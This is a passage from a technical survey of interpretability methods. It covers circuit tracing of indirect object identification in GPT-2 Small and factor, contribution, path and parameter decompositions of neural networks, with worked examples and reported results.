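| Both | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Only "look for a name" | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Only "avoid John" | 0, −2, 0 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |

If the head adds 5 to a name's logit for each unit of attention, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 5 × (0.787 − 0.107) = 3.4. Removing the "avoid John" factor reduces this difference to zero. But if we hold the attention weights fixed, removing the factor changes nothing, because the head copies only from the source tokens. A trace with fixed attention would therefore give this factor no edge through the head, even though the factor determines the answer.

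Looking only at the score for "Mary" would not help either, because "Avoid John" contributes nothing to that score. It raises the attention to "Mary" from 0.47 to 0.79 by lowering a competing score.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like this one. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

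| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Marks that token as following "John" |
| Duplicate Token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Sends a similar signal |
| S-Inhibition | The last token | The second "John" | Steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
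| Name Mover | The last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | The last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | The last token | Varies | Takes over if someone ablates the Name Movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the preference for "Mary" most directly. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To check that these heads copy names, they multiplied the stream at a name by each head's value and output weights and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

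One step further back, four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the Name Movers' queries. Patching these heads increased the Name Movers' attention to the first "John". The heads carry one signal for the identity of the repeated name and another for the position of its first occurrence. Both signals matter, but the position signal has the larger effect.

The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This caused at least 88% of the drop they got by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The model therefore passes along a pointer to the name as well as the name itself.

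The circuit scores 87%, which is 0.46 logits short of the full model. A smaller version without the Backup and Negative Name Movers differed from the model by only 0.1 logits. Random ablations showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because they reduced the model's performance much less than the circuit's. The full circuit is also incomplete, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart.

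If the model does reject names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. It chose the wrong name 23% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

The MLPs stayed active throughout. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads explain how information moves between tokens, but not everything that happens to it on the way.

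### Automated searches for heads and edges

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers soon automated the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. It replaces the value on each edge in turn with its value from another prompt, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge.

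Edge attribution patching, from Syed, Rager and Conmy, estimates all the effects together. If a is the earlier unit's output, a′ is its output on the other prompt, and x is the later unit's input, the estimated effect on the score m is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂x.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge. It is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the softmax is nearly saturated and only large changes have much effect.

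Both methods need a second prompt for each input, and the design of that prompt can change which circuit they find. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this by looking for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt. They report perfect precision against the known IOI heads for the ten highest-ranked units in GPT-2 Small. However, they define a head by its value and output weights alone, so their ranking can show that a head matters but not how it selects a token to attend to.

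### Two heads are enough in a small transformer

A network trained only on IOI can solve it with a much smaller circuit. Adhikari (2025) used transformers without MLPs or normalization in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker, and the network must produce the other name. With six possible names, there are only 60 inputs.

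A single layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. Splitting the same number of parameters between two heads gave perfect accuracy. The output of one head lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and that of the other lay closest to their difference. In the idealized case,

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary.

The real heads were less tidy, and the second also contained some of the sum.

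Adhikari also trained a two-layer network with one head per layer, then subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when he removed it from the queries, 93% from the values and 27% from the keys. If these are percentage points, the network got every answer wrong without that output in the queries, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The subtraction may therefore have done more than remove information, perhaps by creating activations that the network never encountered in training.

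The perfect score shows that two heads can implement the task in this fixed format, but not that the network could handle new combinations of names, because every training batch contained all 60 inputs. GPT-2 Small has to handle many sentence forms and many other tasks, which may be why its circuit is so much larger.

### Finding signals in a head's singular vectors

A list of heads leaves out what passes between them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, isolate these signals by applying the singular value decomposition to each head's query-key matrix:

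W_QᵀW_K = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

(They also fold in the biases.) Leaving out the division by √d_head, the attention score becomes a sum of 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 Small:

S_ij = Σ_k (h_iᵀu_k) σ_k (v_kᵀh_j).

A term is large and positive if the destination has a strong component along u_k and the source has a matching one along v_k. Franco and Crovella say that a head "fires" when it puts more than half of its attention on one source token. When a head fires, a few large positive terms usually account for the score, typically 20 or fewer and often two or three. Head 4.11, a Previous Token head, relied mainly on a single term. Head 3.0, a Duplicate Token head, used many, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

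Their tracing method has four steps:

1. For a head that fires, set aside as noise the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are all positive.
2. Project the output of every earlier head onto the directions u_k at the destination token and v_k at the source token, using only the remaining terms.
3. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
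4. If an earlier head also fires, repeat the process from there.

The method needs one forward pass and no second prompt. Franco and Crovella ran it on 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three Name Movers. The most frequent edges connected 21 heads. Such a trace could reach 16 of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and it found 11 of them, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Some of the other ten heads may be real parts of the computation that the earlier study missed, but the overlap alone is not enough to tell. When Franco and Crovella used whole outputs instead of the selected directions, the trace missed most of the known heads.

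They also tested individual edges by removing only the signal that one head sends to another. This barely changed the stream, whose cosine similarity to the original was generally above 0.999, yet removing almost any of the tested edges reduced the model's preference for the right name. Strengthening the signals increased that preference. Exceptions included edges into head 9.6 whose removal lowered that head's attention score but improved the model's answer.

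The first step discards every negative term, and sometimes positive ones too. Suppose a score of 4 is the sum of 5, 3, 1, −2 and −3. The last four terms add up to −1, so the method treats them as noise and keeps only the 5. The trace then omits both the −3 and the 3 it cancels, although removing either would change the score a lot.

A trace that follows only firing heads and positive terms can't explain why a head did not attend to a token, a limitation Franco and Crovella acknowledge. They observed that strong negative terms help determine when a head does not fire, and that each head then uses a consistent set of terms, completely different from the set it uses when it fires.

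### Inhibition with non-negative coefficients

A factor model has the same problem if we assume that everything in it must be positive. Attention weights and coefficients are never negative, so in the transport formula

α_ij c_sj rᵀW_O W_V d_s

only the last part, rᵀW_O W_V d_s, can make the edge negative. Negative Name Movers are an example. The more strongly they attend to "Mary", the more they lower its logit, so the factor for "Mary" has a negative edge to that logit. In an attention score, the sign comes from d_sᵀW_QᵀW_K d_t in the same way, as with "avoid John".

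There are two ways to represent this inhibition with non-negative coefficients. Edges can have either sign, so that a factor can suppress a later unit, or directions can have negative entries, as in semi-NMF. For example, the second head in Adhikari's network writes roughly "Mary − John", which could be a single factor with a signed direction and a positive coefficient.

A signal whose amount can change sign still needs two factors, as the quotation-mark signal in the weight-sparse network does. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends of each singular vector as separate features with non-negative values. Three singular vectors for each of the query, key, value and output parts of 512 heads therefore give 12,288 features instead of 6,144. Franco and Crovella choose the signs of u_k and v_k for each pair of tokens so that, when a head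 fires, the selected directions form a cone in which larger amounts always raise the score. Their cone resembles the cone of non-negative factors, but its directions come from the weights.

The softmax also makes the sign of an attention signal partly a matter of convention. Lowering the score of "John" by 2 has the same effect as raising all the other scores by 2. A method that measures attention after the softmax can therefore detect some inhibition as a positive effect on the chosen token.

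Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) made this change to the tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They pair every earlier component with every singular direction, estimate how much each pair raises the final attention weight, and remove the highest-scoring pairs until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal can now score highly by weakening a competing token. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges under the previous version to 85 nodes and 154 edges.

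In the trace of "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal to the "Kelly" token that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition heads, writes the same signal to the last token. Name Mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. Suppressing "Jack" and matching "Kelly" both describe this step, which two non-negative factors with a positive pair weight could represent.

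The labels are only suggestive. In the paper's own test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also stops tracing at MLPs, so it does not show what caused an MLP to write a signal.

### Naming the query, key and value routes

A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, and an edge that doesn't specify the route leaves out part of the explanation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, label the route at every step from the input to the output. They fix all attention weights and neuron activations at their values from one run, then pass credit backwards from the answer's logit. A head's credit goes first to its source tokens, according to how much each contributed to its output. Each token's share then divides equally among three branches:

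- **Query:** components that wrote to the destination token, in proportion to their part of the attention score.
- **Key:** components that wrote to the source token, in proportion to their part of the same score.
- **Value:** components that wrote to the source token, in proportion to their part of the vector that the head copies.

One of the resulting paths for IOI starts at the second "John", passes through the first MLP and enters head 8.6 by the value branch.

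They compared the paths on 100 prompts with the connections Wang and colleagues had found by intervention. Among heads after layer 0, S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 in the Name Movers' query branch and appeared in every trace. In the Name Movers' key branch, their median rank was 10 and they appeared in 48% of traces. The method also found the Duplicate Token and Induction heads in the S-Inhibition heads' value branch, and the Previous Token heads in the Induction heads' key branch, each in at least 95% of traces.

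Credit can be negative, so these paths can include inhibition. But it measures contribution during one run, not the effect of an intervention. Components in layer 0 received high credit even on sentences with no repeated name, rather like a bias, whereas credit for the known IOI heads dropped on those sentences. Chen and colleagues also chose to split credit equally among the branches, so it can't show whether queries matter more than values. Adhikari's separate ablations of the three routes test this more directly.

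We could use the same formulas with factors in place of heads and MLPs, because the residual stream is a sum of factors plus an error. Each attention step would then have a query factor, a key factor and a value factor, and we would also have to assign some credit to the error in every branch.

### Heads compared with factors

The architecture fixes the attention heads, so every researcher who studies GPT-2 Small starts with the same 144 heads. Heads are easy to ablate, and using them as units introduces no reconstruction error. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam and colleagues trained a gate on every head and classified heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant to a task. They found, however, that a head's role depended on its interactions with other heads.

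A head can also carry several signals. The S-Inhibition heads send both a name and a position, and ablating a whole head removes both. Name Mover 9.9 does the same job whichever name comes first, but Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that the signals it receives in the two orders have negative cosine similarity. A graph of heads would have the same node for both orders and could hide this difference.

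Conversely, several heads can carry one signal. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a language model reassembles words that its tokenizer has split. Patching one head in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap between the two runs, and patching two others together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% obtained by adding the separate effects. The effect came almost entirely through the heads' values, and patching queries, keys or attention patterns made little difference.

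A factor could represent such a signal as one unit. For example, a factor fitted to the residual stream after layer 8 could combine the position signals from all four S-Inhibition heads, with a separate factor for the repeated name. If the fit separated the two signals, removing the position factor would test the position signal while leaving the name signal in place. To find which heads wrote the position signal, researchers would still need to subtract the factor's direction from each head's output separately, and then from all four together in case one head compensates for the loss of another.

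## Factoring effects or weights instead of activations

A neuron can be very active without affecting the output. On the input (1, 0), h₁ is the most active neuron in the example network's first layer, with an activation of 2. But p = ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 2) is zero on this input whether h₁ is 2 or 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from h₂. NMF is fitted only to reproduce the activations, so it still gives h₁ twice the weight of h₂ in the factor (2, 1, 0).

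One alternative is to measure what each neuron contributes to the output and factorize those contributions. Another is to split up the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Contributions in the example network

Integrated gradients is a common way to measure contributions. Choose a baseline input, here (0, 0), and move from it to the actual input in a straight line. At each small step, multiply the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output y with respect to that neuron, and add up the results:

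C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j)(dh_j/dα) dα,

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the change in output, provided that no route bypasses the layer. On the input (1, 1), p stays at zero for the first half of the line, so h₁ and h₃ get credit only for the second half.

| Input | Activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
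| (1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 4 |

Two non-negative factors, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), fit the contributions exactly. The first is the route through q and the second the route through p, whereas the activation factors corresponded to the two input numbers. The contributions no longer show which number was present, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same contributions. The factors aren't unique either, since (1, 2, 1) could replace (1, 0, 1) and fit equally well.

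### Non-negative task decomposition

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) present an early version of this idea in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*. Their matrix has one row for each hidden unit, in any layer, and one column for each of the network's inputs and outputs. For each input column, they replace that input with its mean over the training data and record the root-mean-square change in each hidden unit. For each output column, they replace each hidden unit with its mean and record the change in that output. They rescale both kinds of entry to run from 0 to 1, then factor the matrix with Lee and Seung's updates.

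In the notation A ≈ DC, each column of D is a group of hidden units. The matching row of C, which Watanabe and colleagues call a task, lists the inputs the group depends on and the outputs it affects.

They first tested the method on data from three independent networks, each with two hidden layers. They trained one network on all the data, and the method separated it into three tasks. Each task mainly linked the inputs and outputs of one original network. The tasks included units from both hidden layers.

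Watanabe and colleagues had no known answer to compare with for their other two networks. One network predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from 36 months of earlier prices, and one of its groups predicted taro and radish prices mainly from the price of taro a month and a year earlier. The other network recognized ten kinds of simple drawing, and one of its groups identified crosses and ribbons mainly from pixels near the centre. The researchers did not ablate any of these groups to check the descriptions.

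The matrix entries come from interventions, so they measure causal effects. But taking the root mean square removes the sign, so a unit that always raises an output by 1 has the same entry as one that always lowers it by 1. The entries are also averages over the training data, so there is no coefficient for an individual input. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't show which input values lead to which outputs, and that they had no statistical method for choosing the number of tasks.

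### Factoring sensitivity to the parameters

NPEFF (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization) measures how changes to a model's parameters would alter its predictions. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, compute a Fisher matrix for each example x:

F(x) = E_y[g_y g_yᵀ],

where g_y is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the parameters, and the average is over answers y in proportion to the probability that the model gives them. A small parameter change δ alters the model's predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

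NPEFF approximates the matrix for example i as a non-negative sum:

F(x_i) ≈ Σ_j C_ji u_j u_jᵀ, with C_ji ≥ 0.

Substituting this into the formula for the change in predictions gives ½ Σ_j C_ji (u_j·δ)². A large coefficient C_ji therefore means the model is sensitive to changes along u_j when it processes example i. The entries of u_j can have either sign, as in semi-NMF, but u_j and −u_j give the same matrix, so a component can show that part of the model matters for an answer but not whether it promotes or suppresses that answer.

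For a model with billions of parameters, each Fisher matrix would have quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel store a few gradient vectors per example instead of the full matrix. They use random projections to compress each vector to 8,192 or 16,192 numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between vectors. They then alternate between a multiplicative update for the coefficients and gradient descent for the u_j.

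They applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks, ranging from judging whether a film review was positive (512 components) to answering trivia questions (2,048 components). They report that NPEFF was better than gradient clustering or SAEs at separating several influences on a single prediction. Gradient clustering assigns each example to one group, so it can't represent a mixture. A version of NPEFF that needs less compute, using only the gradient for the model's top answer, worked about as well when there were few possible answers but missed some influences when there were many.

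To test a component, Matena and Raffel estimate u_j in the full parameter space, which is possible if most of its entries are close to zero. They then change the model's parameters in that direction, and report that this selectively disrupts the predictions associated with the component. This experiment is a useful check on the projections and the factorization, but it isn't an independent test of what the component means, because the Fisher matrix already describes how predictions respond to small parameter changes. A component can also involve parameters from many layers, and NPEFF doesn't give the order in which the model uses them.

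### Positive and negative contributions in image networks

CODEC (contribution decomposition) applies integrated gradients to hidden neurons. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used it on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with 50,000 ImageNet images. They measured how much each channel contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class.

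They added up each channel's contributions over all positions in the image, then trained an SAE on these sums for each layer. Each SAE had three times as many features, which they call modes, as its layer had channels. The modes and their amounts are non-negative, as in NMF. However, their standard settings squeeze each amount into the range from 0 to 1 and replace anything below 0.9 with zero, so a mode is either absent or present at nearly full strength. The SAEs explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average, and SAEs trained on activations explained 84%.

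At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and increasingly so in deeper layers. To study the signs of contributions, Melander and colleagues separated positive and negative ones at each position before adding them up. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This correlation weakened with depth, so later channels more often had contributions of mostly one sign. They suggest this may be because edges and textures are highly correlated across an image and early channels need both signs to remove these correlations, but they did not test this.

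The modes themselves leave out inhibition because Melander and colleagues fitted them only to positive contributions. In ResNet-50, they also summed each channel's contributions across positions before removing negative values, so a channel that contributed 3 at one position and −3 at another would count as zero.

To intervene on a class, they found the modes most strongly correlated with it and ablated the channels with the largest weights in those modes. For black widow spiders, ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes worked better than activation modes and required ablating fewer channels to remove a class. Some of that advantage is expected because contributions already measure effects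 on the score of the top class.

Their results for ViT-B, an image transformer, are better evidence that activity and effect can differ. In the residual stream, activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the channels in a class's activation mode lowered performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels represent a class while working against it. Ablating MLP neurons and attention outputs had weaker effects, partly because removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%.

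### Contributions of whole paths

A neuron's total contribution can also hide effects that cancel. If one route from the neuron raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, its contribution is zero. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, therefore score every path from input to output separately. For a path through units with activations a₀, a₁, …, a_L, the score is

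∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_{L−1}) ⋯ (∂a₁/∂a₀)(da₀/dα) dα.

To score a path, the method multiplies the slopes along it and adds up the products as the input moves away from the baseline. The scores of all the paths through a neuron sum to its contribution, and those of all the paths in the network sum to the change in output. In the example network on the input (1, 1), four paths have nonzero scores, two through p and two through q, and each path contributes 1 to the output of 4. Other researchers used the same score in 2020 under the name "influence paths", but Liu and colleagues use these sums to compare cancellation at different levels of detail.

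**Finding the strongest paths.** A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues find the k paths with the largest absolute scores without listing them all:

1. Work backwards from the output to find the largest product of slopes that could follow each neuron, at each step of the integration.
2. Use these products to calculate the highest score that any completion of a partial path could reach.
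3. Extend the partial path with the highest limit by one layer, and return the extensions to the queue. A finished path gets its exact score.
4. When a finished path reaches the top of the queue, record it, because no remaining path can have a higher score. Continue until there are k paths.

Finding the 100,000 strongest paths in the 12-layer network took 11 minutes on a laptop. The search used up to 80 GB of memory, however, and its running time on larger networks is not guaranteed. The slopes between individual neurons in one pair of GPT-2 Small's layers would take up 2.5 TB.

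**Cancellation.** In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a first-layer neuron that was active on images of 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Its 16,384 paths to that score made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Across the first layer, cancellation was about three times as large when measured over paths as when measured over edges to the next layer. Networks trained from other random starts gave similar results.

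They also argue that the computation is sparser in paths than in edges or neurons. Less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the change in output, compared with about 1% of the edges and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. A reader would still need to group the paths. In a model of the mouse retina, Liu and colleagues grouped 256 paths between channels by PCA, and four components explained 88% of the variance for one cell. To use NMF, they would have had to put the positive and negative parts of the scores in separate rows.

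To validate the scores, they compared them with path patching for the 100 strongest paths from the digit neuron. The effect of patching a path depends on which other paths they patch at the same time, so they tried 3,001 combinations. The scores were close to the measured effects, with errors much smaller than many of the differences between combinations. The total scores also predicted what happened when they patched all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones. Most of the strongest paths stayed the same when they used a grey, white or average image as the baseline instead of a black one.

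Removing a unit can still change the output when its contribution is zero. One of their toy models computes a + b − ab. If a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1. The direct path from a contributes 1 and its path through the product contributes −1, for a total of zero. But setting a to zero would raise the output to 2. The score averages a's effect over different states of b, and in this model it equals the Shapley value.

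Liu and colleagues also applied the method to pairs of attention heads in ViT-B. Paths through a head in block 3 and a head in block 9 contributed less than paths that went through one head and bypassed the other along the residual stream. The paths through two heads made both positive and negative contributions, and some patterns changed sign between images of the same class.

### Splitting up the weights

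Parameter decomposition divides the network's weight matrices into simpler pieces and determines which pieces each input needs. It writes a matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of v_c is in the layer's input and writes that amount of u_c to the output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so in principle they can separate features in superposition. The subcomponents' entries can have either sign, but a second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every token. These importances are non-negative, like factor coefficients, but they measure whether the original network needs a subcomponent, not how active it is.

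In the example network, the weights from the first layer to p are (1, 0, 1) and those to q are (0, 1, 0), so we can use one subcomponent for each. The input (1, 0) needs only the subcomponent for q, because p is zero with or without its own subcomponent. The input (1, 1) needs both. These are the same two routes as in the contribution factors.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. Training keeps the importances low while requiring the output to stay nearly the same and the subcomponents to add up to the original weights. A subcomponent with an importance of zero can therefore be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing but removing one changes the output, so SPD has to treat both as important.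 A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss both subcomponents.

### An induction circuit and two facts about athletes

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A word can matter in one position but not in another, so they added a small attention network that uses the other tokens when assigning importances.

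They first decomposed an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Each sequence contains a special marker twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the first marker. SPD recovered the expected two-step induction circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish among 128 possible tokens.

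The decomposition closely reproduced the model's output and its second-layer attention (divergence 0.002), but its first-layer attention differed noticeably (divergence 0.385). The difference could be at tokens that don't affect the answer, but matching outputs still don't guarantee a match at every step.

They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences together required 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were specific to Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict his sport but had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. After the Woods edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected the association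 from Woods to golf but not the one from golf to Woods.

With so little data, the fit could build a new circuit from parts of the weights that neither sentence needs, instead of finding the model's own circuit. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training. They also checked the edits on 100 artificial facts. The count of 96 leaves out some of the computation, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens.

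### Decomposing a complete small language model

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers. Besides random multipliers, they use multipliers optimized to do as much damage as possible. They call this adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

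VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever used. An average token needed 205 of them. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 when the subcomponents were multiplied by random values, and to 2.99 when each was multiplied by its importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training.

The decomposition held up less well under deliberate attack. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore can't be removed without changing the predictions. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

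VPD needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objectives, although VPD performed better when tested on an objective it was not trained on. Giving VPD more subcomponents did not increase the number it used, whereas larger transcoders tended to split broad features into narrower ones.

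**Attention.** The subcomponents of the query and key matrices can span all the heads in a layer. For a head with weights W_Q and W_K, the attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

h_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K h_j = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·h_i)(u_c·u_d)(v_d·h_j),

where c refers to query subcomponents, d refers to key subcomponents, and the u vectors contain only the entries for that head. (The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which makes the middle term depend on the distance between tokens.) This is the same kind of sum as the one over pairs of factors, except that the directions come from the weights.

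One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, direct attention to the previous token or other recent tokens. Removing this pair's contribution to the attention score eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. A graph with heads as units would have represented this one mechanism as several.

Another query subcomponent is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because the matching key subcomponents respond to those words. After "she", the subcomponent can be just as active but have no effect, like h₁ on the input (1, 0).

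Braun and colleagues also used the subcomponents to build attribution graphs, and edited some of them by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

### Compared with activation factors

| What researchers factorize | Output they have to choose | Inhibition | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (NMF or semi-NMF) | None | Needs separate edges | Needs separate edges |
| Effects of inputs and units (task decomposition) | All output units | Loses the sign | Not studied |
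| Fisher matrices (NPEFF) | A set of possible answers | Loses the sign | Includes attention weights but does not separate their roles |
| Neuron contributions (CODEC) | One number | Measured, but absent from the modes | Covers head outputs in an image transformer |
| Path contributions (grouped by PCA) | One number | Keeps the sign | Covers pairs of heads in an image transformer |
| Weights (parameter decomposition) | The full prediction | Keeps the sign | Covers queries, keys, values and outputs |

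Activation factors take little compute because researchers only have to run the network forwards before fitting them. Contributions also require gradients. For ResNet-50, integrated gradients took 4.1 hours over all 16 layers, and a simpler measure, activation times gradient, took 1.3 hours. Training each layer's SAE took only three to seven minutes. Parameter decomposition probably takes much more compute, because every training step runs the model with altered weights and the search for damaging multipliers adds more runs.

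Activation factors also stay the same whichever target we want to explain, whereas contributions depend on the target. In the example network, changing the target from the final output to p changes the contributions on the input (1, 1) from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 1), so h₂ no longer contributes. This dependence is helpful for explaining one behaviour, but researchers have to measure the contributions again for each new target.

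Contributions could make it easier to share factors across layers, because they are in the same units everywhere. On the input (1, 1), the first layer's contributions add up to 4, and so do those of p and q. If we stack both layers in the order (h₁, h₂, h₃, p, q), two shared factors fit all three inputs:

(0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2, 0).

The first factor groups h₂ with q, and the second groups h₁ and h₃ with p, as in the real network. When we stacked the activations, the factors wrongly grouped h₁ with q. The correct factors aren't the only exact solution, since (1, 2, 1, 2, 2) could replace the second, but a preference for directions with more zeros would select them. CODEC fits each layer separately, so it does not test whether sharing factors across layers works in a trained network.

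## What tests on small networks have found

No academic paper appears to have used shared non-negative factors to trace a computation through a small network from start to finish, or to have compared the result with circuits of neurons or attention heads for the same task. An informal write-up may exist, but the published evidence covers the steps separately.

Two papers on image classifiers come closest to tracing computation with shared factors. *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* and its follow-up, *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, fit shared coefficients across several layers, but neither traces edges or ablates a path. The follow-up also examines whether groups of neurons become more coherent in deeper layers. Comparisons with other units are also limited. Barez and colleagues note that semi-NMF has competed well with SAEs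 in small-scale evaluations, but that there are few systematic comparisons at large scale.

### Making a game-playing network blind to chosen objects

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports perhaps the most direct causal test of non-negative factors in a small network. The network plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player has to dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and it receives one 64 × 64 image at a time. It outputs a probability for each possible action and a "value", which is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level.

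The researchers factorized the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel contributed to the value at each position in the image. They put the positive and negative contributions in separate columns and applied NMF. The factors corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. With only a few factors, contributions picked out the important objects better than activations did.

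To make the network blind to an object, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the factor's direction v. The edit has the same effect as replacing every activation vector a with

a − v (v·a)/(v·v).

They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
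| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits mainly affected the intended object. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

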